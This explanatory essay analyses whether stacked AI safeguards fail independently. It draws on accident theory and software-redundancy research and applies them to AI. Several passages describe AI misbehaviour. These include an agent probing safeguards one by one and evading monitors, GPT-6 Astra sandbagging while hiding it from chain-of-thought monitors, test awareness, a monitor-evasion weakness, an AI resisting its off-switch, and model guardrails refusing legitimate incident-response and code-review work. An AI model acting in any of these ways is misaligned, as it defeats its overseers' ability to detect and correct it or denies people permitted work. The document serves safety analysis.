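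Safeguards can make the parts of a system more tightly coupled. When OpenAI's Control Room breaks, it cuts off every research job, so one fault can stop otherwise unrelated work. An outage also followed when OpenAI's protective circuit breaker paused part of its computing system, a small example of a safeguard contributing to an accident.

Still, most AI systems are easier to interrupt safely than nuclear reactors. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down, so they have to keep cooling it. A developer can usually pause a coding agent for a day and lose only time. An agent that is halfway through moving a company's customer records is an exception.

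The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also involved more complexity than tight coupling. It lasted days, and OpenAI later concluded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Understanding what had happened was harder, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI realized only on July 20 that the breach Hugging Face had announced four days earlier was the incident it was already investigating. By Perrow's standards, many of today's AI systems are closer to the university than to the nuclear plant, but fast groups of agents that act without human approval are becoming more like the nuclear plant.

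### How guardrails hindered Hugging Face's defenders

During the same incident, safeguards also hindered the people trying to contain the damage. Hugging Face had detected the break-in with a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. It then wanted AI agents to analyze the log of the attacker's actions, which held more than 17,000 events. The agents were meant to reconstruct the timeline, find out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate the real damage from decoys.

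Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' commercial online services. The work involved sending these models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". At that point, it did not know whose models had attacked it.

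Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download. It ran the model on its own computers, so it didn't have to send another company the attacker's data or the stolen passwords that data referred to. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

In a later technical report, Hugging Face named the models that had refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI had reduced similar safeguards on its own models for the test that led to the attack. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that the same type of guardrail was loose on the attacking side and strict on the defending side.

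Some people took this as an argument against guardrails. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on freely available models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His company was more cautious in its disclosure. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack.

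One remedy is for providers to verify defenders in advance and relax the guardrails for them. In April, the security researcher Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) described a refusal from Claude Code with a link to apply for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A security executive therefore overstated the gap when later telling SecureWorld that no leading provider offered such verification. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the program covered Opus and Sonnet, so it might not have helped with Fable.

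Anthropic has since expanded the program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on October 6, describes a level of access for defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis. The company aims to review applications for this access within two days, and warns that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked. Hugging Face's attacker moved through several internal systems in one weekend, so a company that applied only after an attack began could easily get its answer too late.

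The guardrails also interfere with more ordinary defensive work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter on an AI education company's site, describes a team that asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of its own open-source project. The letter reports that one stopped early and the other proposed handing the work to a less capable model, which may miss security flaws.

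The Hugging Face case partly supports Perrow, because the guardrails worked as designed and the trouble came from how they interacted with another company's emergency. But it isn't a clear example of a system accident, because Anthropic already knew that its guardrails could block legitimate defenders and had set up a program to deal with that. The guardrails also didn't cause the break-in, and Hugging Face has not said how long the refusals delayed it. Hugging Face could replace one model with another, much as a university can replace a professor, and that allowed it to recover.

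### High-reliability organizations

Another group of researchers studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. Their main examples were aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They credited the low accident rates to agreement that safety and performance both come first, constant learning, heavy use of redundancy, and training that lets people act on their own within a clear chain of command.

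Their account of aircraft carriers differs from Perrow's view on two points. At least three people share control over setting the arresting gear, which stops a plane as it lands, and the researchers thought this made landings safer. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing despite the ship's strict hierarchy, which suggests that central control and local initiative can coexist.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that these organizations run the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The researchers themselves wrote that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the examples support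 Perrow's view that loosely coupled systems are safer.

AI developers know much less about their models than aircraft carrier crews know about their ships, so heavy redundancy may not work as well for them. The carrier rule about aborting a landing is easier to copy. Junior sailors can abort a landing alone because the decision is simple and can only stop the landing. OpenAI similarly requires responders to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

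### Leveson's reply to both schools

In her paper with Dulac and Marais, Nancy Leveson agrees with much of what Perrow says about redundancy but objects that he treats it as the only way for engineers to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that don't need to interact, or simplify the design. A plug that fits only the correct socket, for example, prevents wiring mistakes without a second person to check the wiring. If every safety measure made a system more complex, the most dangerous systems could not be made safe, and Perrow concluded that society should not build them.

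They also accuse both schools of confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though its parts probably worked as specified. The landing legs produced a stray signal when they unfolded. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut off the engines too early and the lander crashed. A second copy of the same software would have done the same. Conversely, an operator who breaks a bad rule to prevent an accident is unreliable but safe. Hugging Face's experience fits this distinction, since a guardrail that blocks malicious code every time is very reliable but of no use to someone who has to study that code.

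The paper's title page is dated 2011, although MIT hosts it in a file labeled 2026. One of its diagrams has a 2006 copyright notice, and Leveson and others had published a similar article in 2009. Its claims about software are therefore based on spacecraft and industrial control systems, and were not written with AI agents in mind.

For a coding agent, the advice still seems good. Keeping real passwords off the machine adds no new part, while another filter would. Giving each agent its own machine, with no shared folders, works like the separate sectors in air traffic control. The advice is harder to apply to the model itself, because developers don't know how to make a large model simple enough to understand without losing the abilities people want from it. Some of the complexity Perrow worried about will therefore remain, whatever developers build around the model.

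### What researchers could check

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that Perrow's theory probably can't be disproved. A long record without accidents doesn't rule out one tomorrow. Analysts can also change whether an event counts as a normal accident by changing where they draw the system's boundary. Silvast and Kelman still think engineers should learn the theory, because society keeps building systems as if it were false.

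Researchers can test some narrower predictions if they fix the system's boundary and the time period in advance. One is that safeguards will cause a growing share of incidents as developers add more of them. Companies could record whether each safeguard stopped an incident, missed it or helped cause it. If total harm stopped falling as companies added safeguards, and safeguards caused much of the remaining harm, that would be good evidence for Perrow's argument. If harm kept falling and safeguards rarely caused any, his argument would look much weaker for AI. Because models also change over time, a company would learn more by giving a new safeguard to some teams several months before the others.

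Researchers could test the effect of coupling by adding a delay before some agents' actions take effect. If Perrow is right, those agents should make about as many small mistakes as the rest but have fewer large accidents, because people would have time to step in.

Sagan's claim that people rely on one another to check would be the easiest to test. Anthropic has already measured how often people stop a dangerous command from a coding agent. In a new study, researchers could tell half the participants that an automatic reviewer will also check each command, and see whether that half stops fewer dangerous ones. A drop might not matter much for coding agents, since Anthropic's testers caught very little that its reviewer had missed, but less careful checking by the staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert is false would matter a great deal.

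## The case that safeguards fail against a system more capable than they assumed

The accidents Perrow studied happened by chance, as when a stuck valve coincided with a misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island. The most pessimistic camp worries that an AI system searching for ways to reach its goals will find the gaps in its safeguards. Its members doubt that methods meant for chance failures will stop such a system, especially one that searches better than its developers expected.

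### Chance and search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a computer security professional and a philanthropist. The professional describes a program that receives about a kilobyte of input, which allows roughly $10^{2400}$ different inputs. Suppose $10^{100}$ of those make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input does so is

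$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

At a billion inputs a second, random testing would take about $10^{2291}$ seconds on average to find the first failure, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Someone who understands the program has a much better chance, because they can work out what a bad input would look like and construct one.

Yudkowsky thinks a system's search for ways around a safeguard matters more than whether the system is hostile. A coding agent that keeps trying to install a charting package may look for a way around a network block without aiming to harm anyone.

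In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when the holes in the layers line up by chance, but a capable system can search for the holes. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, notes that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target the weakest point of each. A government's hackers, for example, could get past any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs by using flaws that nobody else knows about. A commenter compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank.

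This objection also applies to Dung and Mai's work on which safety techniques tend to fail under the same conditions. A capable adversary could make safeguards fail together even if accidents almost never would, so a low correlation between failures in ordinary use would be little reassurance.

In a similar case in the dialogue, the philanthropist suggests encrypting a computer's password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the same machine. Using seven keys in seven hiding places may add little protection, because an intruder who has found two of them has probably learned to read the whole disk and can read the other five as well. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but can't turn back into the password, so an intruder who reads the disk still doesn't have the passwords.

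Yudkowsky accepts redundancy, and would still restrict access to the file in case the hash has a secret flaw. He objects to relying on a series of weak defenses when none of them is strong enough to hold by itself.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Dung and Mai's ten poor safeguards each failed 1 time in 10, so all ten would fail together by chance only 1 time in 10 billion. But an agent that can work on the safeguards one at a time, tell when it has got past one, and keep trying would need about ten attempts for each, or 100 in total.

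Monitoring makes this harder. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt gets past a safeguard, and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt triggers an alert that stops the agent. The chance that the agent gets past all $n$ safeguards is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}\right)^n$$

With ten safeguards, a 10% chance of success per attempt and a 5% chance of an alert per failure, the agent gets through about 2% of the time. If a new model succeeds on half its attempts, it gets through about 61% of the time. If the new model is also harder to monitor, so that only 1% of its failures trigger an alert, the figure rises to 91%.

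These numbers are invented, and some safeguards don't allow partial progress. But the steep rise explains why this camp puts little weight on a good record against weaker models. A developer who had watched the old model fail 98% of the time might reasonably but wrongly expect the same safeguards to hold against the new one.

Dung and Mai think at least four of the seven alignment methods they reviewed could fail if AI became extremely capable or improved in sudden jumps. One of the four is training from human feedback, in which people reward the answers they judge to be good. The method stops working when people can no longer tell whether an answer is true.

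### What the replies assume

Many people reply that current models are not consistently trying to defeat their safeguards. A model that oversteps only occasionally is closer to a random fault, and layered safeguards work well against random faults. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

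This reply depends on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, includes an evaluation by Apollo Research that casts some doubt on this. In 41% of samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had only a few days, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The reply also depends on only hostile models searching for gaps, but a model that is very persistent about finishing its task might search for them too.

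Another reply, from OscarD, is that even a layer that probably won't stop an attacker can delay it, reveal it and use up its resources. The calculation above supports this. Without alerts, even the weaker agent would eventually get past all ten safeguards, while a 5% chance of an alert is enough to stop it 98% of the time. But a more capable model makes fewer failed attempts for anyone to notice.

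A commenter on OscarD's post objected that safety engineers add barriers because even good ones sometimes fail, and don't use the extra barriers as a reason to weaken each one. OscarD answered that developers have limited resources and must choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. That seems right for money and staff, although some layers, such as an approved list, need little of either.

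The most ambitious reply is that safeguards need to hold only until people build better ones. OscarD thinks the main reasonable plan is probably to have weaker AI systems help work out how to align stronger ones. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve as the models do.

This plan assumes that the helpers are trustworthy and that the defenders' work keeps up with each increase in capability. A former fraud-prevention consultant, commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, wrote that large companies accept some fraud losses every year because perfect security would cost more. The commenter thought this was sensible because losses were unlikely to grow a hundredfold. AI developers have less experience to draw on, and they can't be as confident that the next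 model will be only slightly better at finding gaps. The dialogue itself treats very new kinds of system as a much more serious problem, because their designers have to invent best practices instead of looking them up.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents OpenAI uses to test its containment found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and that training resumed on October 1 after the September pause. But in a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not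 verified the fixes.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence for a chain-of-thought monitor to use than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, mostly because Astra writes less. The gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of reasoning, but Astra remained harder to monitor in a few tests.

Astra also has more control over what it writes and can do more without writing anything. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured both.

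| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (UK AISI's test) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's percentages are for passages of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer reasoning is harder to control. The minutes are how long people take to solve the problems.

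A model with this much control could leave out whatever would give it away. OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Such underperformance would also undermine capability thresholds, since a model could hide the ability they measure.

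Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, which makes them less alarming. Monitors that could also examine the model's actions did much better. In one sabotage test, a sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, although OpenAI's production system sometimes did not rate the sabotage urgent enough to page the security team. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so misconduct that needs a lot of written reasoning should still be visible. UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and warned that its math estimate may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

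When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, the model wrote much less and that monitor caught fewer violations. A monitor with access to the model's actions still caught all the violations.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has gained this control. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalize what the model wrote in its reasoning, and it doesn't attribute the control to the model's new architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that architecture is a looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal calculations before it writes each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

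*Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, considers it very likely that monitoring of this kind will no longer work a year from now. OpenAI is less definite, but expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehavior. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model stays aligned in unfamiliar situations.

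Astra therefore seems to behave better than its predecessor but also to be harder to catch if it misbehaves. This is worrying because people can confirm the improvement only if they can detect misbehavior. One generation of models isn't enough to establish a trend, but the change is in the direction the pessimists predicted.

### Designs that do not need their safeguards

People who accept the argument often want developers to build a system that would be safe even if its safeguards failed. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes that an AI and its operators should never conflict. Designers of an off-switch would first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to protect the switch. They would still keep the AI off the internet, much as engineers build containment around a reactor they don't expect to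 melt down. If the AI tried to escape, the designers would look for the assumption that had failed, even if the containment held.

Arbital acknowledges that nobody knows how to build an AI that won't interfere with its off switch. An AI that has to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it's switched off, so it has a reason to avoid the switch. If its designers make it value having a switch, it may still try to stop people from pressing the switch. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to influence what people want.

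Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to avoid the problem by having no goals. As Dung and Mai describe it, the system has two main parts. One develops theories to explain what it observes, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how uncertain each answer is. The system does not plan or act. Researchers could use it to speed up safety work or as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. For the coding agent, it might estimate the chance that a command would leak a password, and a simple program could refuse any command whose risk exceeded a set limit.

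Dung and Mai find AI designed without goals or planning promising because it avoids several weaknesses that common training methods share. But they expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies strong reasons to use something else. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it. Goals and planning may also emerge in any sufficiently capable system, whether or not its designers want them. Even without goals of its own, a very capable question-answering system could manipulate people or help someone who wants to do harm.

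Designers can also depend less on safeguards that might fail by using formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system will never do some precisely stated thing. For instance, engineers might prove that the network block never forwards data to an unlisted address as long as the hardware works as they assume. Unlike random testing, the proof would cover every possible input, including the rare ones that only a search would find.

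But it would not close the network block's other gaps, such as a password sent to a listed address. Dung and Mai warn that the mathematical definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude every catastrophe, and that systems with proofs may perform too poorly to be used. OscarD would still prefer one strong, simple argument for a superhuman AI's safety to many weaker ones, but accepts that a simple argument can contain an unforeseen mistake. For now, proofs are much more realistic for the conventional software around a model than for the model itself.

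### Limiting capability to what people can oversee

If nobody can yet build such a system, developers could keep their models below the capability level at which oversight fails. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to gain time for security and oversight, but they warned that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

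Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for one.

OpenAI had already paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told Help Net Security that it would delay its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment". It later said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Around the time of its 11-day pause in September, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version that Mowshowitz's post on the company's training guidelines describes as insufficiently aligned.

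These decisions are good evidence that a company will accept some delay for safety, but weaker evidence that companies can keep capability at a level they can oversee. The pauses were short and partial, and OpenAI made them in response to problems it had already found. It had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model, and keeping it from customers doesn't protect against a failure inside the company, like the one in July.

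On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first. The company is moving more than 100 employees to that work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some of the lost time.

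Amodei wants Congress to require such restraint. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

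Any such limit needs a measurement, and the proposals for one are still weak. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Companies would agree not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models to a set standard. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he did not name a first limit and that no binding agreement exists. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't track the tasks people care about, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a model it can't oversee.

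Many people also object that China would overtake a slower United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would probably shrink the American lead without eliminating it.

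This is a reasonable answer to the strongest form of the objection, though it depends on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese developers rely on American work. It also favors the less useful kind of delay, which is holding back finished models. That is the easiest way to preserve the lead, but as ChinaTalk points out, it doesn't slow the growth of capability. Limiting computing power or automated research would do more to keep models at a level people can oversee, but would give up more of the lead.

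## Do safeguards fail independently?

Under the multiplication rule, ten poor safeguards together look almost perfect, but the rule applies only if they fail independently. Much of the disagreement about whether stacking safeguards works is about how far real safeguards depart from independence. Engineers have studied dependent failures in nuclear plants since the 1970s and in software since the 1980s, and researchers are now measuring similar dependence in language models.

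### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor model

In their teaching slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards together, can cancel the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of these failures, starting with the U.S. Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

Engineers look for whatever the redundant parts have in common, such as a design, an installer, a maintenance schedule or a room. Three pumps in one basement may all fail in the same flood. The coding agent's safeguards could have a similar problem if the permission check and the network block read their lists from the same server. An administrator who uploaded the wrong file could weaken both at once. Fail-safe design wouldn't help, because the server would still be running and the file would look valid.

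The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable every safeguard together, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of $n$ safeguards fails with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is about

$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

Suppose each safeguard fails 1 time in 10, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, so $p$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1.

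| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

With three safeguards, the chance of harm is more than ten times what the multiplication rule gives. A fourth hardly lowers it, and adding more cannot bring it below $\beta p$, which is 0.01 here.

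At that point it is better to reduce the shared causes. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would lower the chance of harm with three safeguards to about 0.0059. Designers could instead add a fourth safeguard that the shared cause doesn't affect. If it fails 1 time in 10, independently of the others, the chance of harm drops to about 0.0011, roughly nine times lower than with a fourth safeguard of the same kind.

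The model is crude because a real shared cause often disables only some of the safeguards. More detailed models use separate estimates of how often two, three or more parts fail together. Reactor engineers can base these estimates on records of past failures at many plants. AI safeguards are too new, and change too often, to have a comparable record, so any value of $\beta$ for them is a guess.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

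Pumps often fail because they wear out, and two pumps rarely wear out at the same time, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the success of redundant hardware therefore doesn't automatically carry over to software.

Some engineers hoped to solve this with N-version programming. Separate programmers write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. This greatly improves reliability if the versions contain different mistakes.

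Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

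Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases.

The multiplication rule was much less accurate for larger groups of versions. Three or more versions failed together on 704 cases, while multiplying the same failure rates gives an expected count of less than one. Eight versions failed together on two cases.

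Similar schooling does not seem to explain the result. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected versions from both universities. The programmer with the most experience in such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. One common mistake was checking for only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line.

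Four versions shared a mistake but rarely failed together because of it. They compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer after rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. To learn how often two safeguards will fail together, designers therefore need to run both on the same cases, not just find a weakness they share.

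Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also thought ordinary testing might remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, testing could make each version of the program more reliable while making the remaining failures more alike.

Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The two had tested one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of outside programming experience, and they did not claim that the method never works. They thought it might still make a system reliable enough if engineers used more versions and accounted for shared errors.

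### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why programmers who never meet might still write programs that fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. The average of $\theta$ over all inputs is $p$, the failure rate of a typical version. Two versions chosen at random both fail with probability

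$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The multiplication rule gives only the $p^2$ term, so it is correct if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this was unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on half of these and none of the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs, or 50 times as many. Adding a third version only halves this to 0.25%, whereas the multiplication rule predicts a further hundredfold drop.

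Eckhardt and Lee worked out several hypothetical examples for systems that take a majority vote. In one, the versions failed on average 2 times in 10,000. Getting the whole system below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently. In another, a few inputs caused at least half the versions to fail, so adding versions could not reduce the system's failure rate below 5 in a million.

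AI safeguards usually don't depend on a majority vote, so one network block can stop a leak that every other safeguard missed. Layered safeguards are therefore less fragile than majority votes, but extra safeguards are still useless in cases hard enough to defeat all of them.

A hard case for a coding agent might be a request to "tidy up the old reports", which leaves it unclear whether the user has agreed to let the agent delete anything. The agent, the model that reviews its actions and a person who reads the alert could all misjudge that request, even if they decide separately.

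Anthropic's comparison of its reviewer with human testers is consistent with this. At their overall rate, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer let through, but they stopped only six. The numbers are small, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Different methods have different hard cases

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that programmers develop by different methods. They showed that using different methods can make the versions less likely to fail together, since an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ describe how hard each input is for methods A and B, then

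$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A \, p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. If each method in the example above has its own 2% of hard inputs, the chance that both versions fail depends on how much the two sets of inputs overlap.

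| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5% |
| Half | 0.25% |
| 2%, the overlap expected by chance | 0.01% |
| None | Never |

An ambiguous request is hard for every safeguard that has to judge what the user wanted, but it doesn't affect a network block. The block has different hard cases, such as a password sent to a permitted site, and a model that reads the outgoing data may catch some of those easily.

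Littlewood and Miller's result is a good reason to prefer diverse safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much two real safeguards overlap. Developers can measure that by testing, but only up to a point. If three safeguards each miss 1 harmful case in 10 and fail independently, about one of 1,000 harmful test cases should get past all three. With $\beta = 0.1$, about 11 should, a difference a developer could easily notice.

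Safeguards are much harder to prove independent when the predicted failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence for life-critical software, and that subjective arguments aren't strong enough to replace them. This removes much of the practical appeal of multiplying failure rates. Developers hoped to avoid an enormous test of all the safeguards together by measuring each one separately, but they would have to run that test to confirm directly that ten weak safeguards fail independently.

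### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai examined whether techniques for making a model itself behave well have weaknesses in common. They chose seven techniques, including training from human feedback and Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals. The other five are:

- AI feedback, in which a second model rewards answers according to a written set of rules.
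- Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model that, if the method works, ends up better at the task than its supervisor.
- Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then adjust them.
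- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one.

Dung and Mai compared these with seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. For each of the 49 combinations, they used existing research and their own reasoning, rather than new experiments, to decide whether the condition was a weakness of the technique. In the table, "yes" means that it is.

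| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or lost performance | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
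| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Models generalize dangerously from alignment training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. All three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and all assume that a supervisor can tell good work from bad. They are also the easiest of the seven techniques to adopt, so a developer who chose on that basis could end up with three that do little to back each other up.

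Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose a model pretending to be aligned that representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering doesn't depend on two models not colluding, or on a person being able to judge their arguments. According to the table, dangerous generalization is the only clear weakness they share. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

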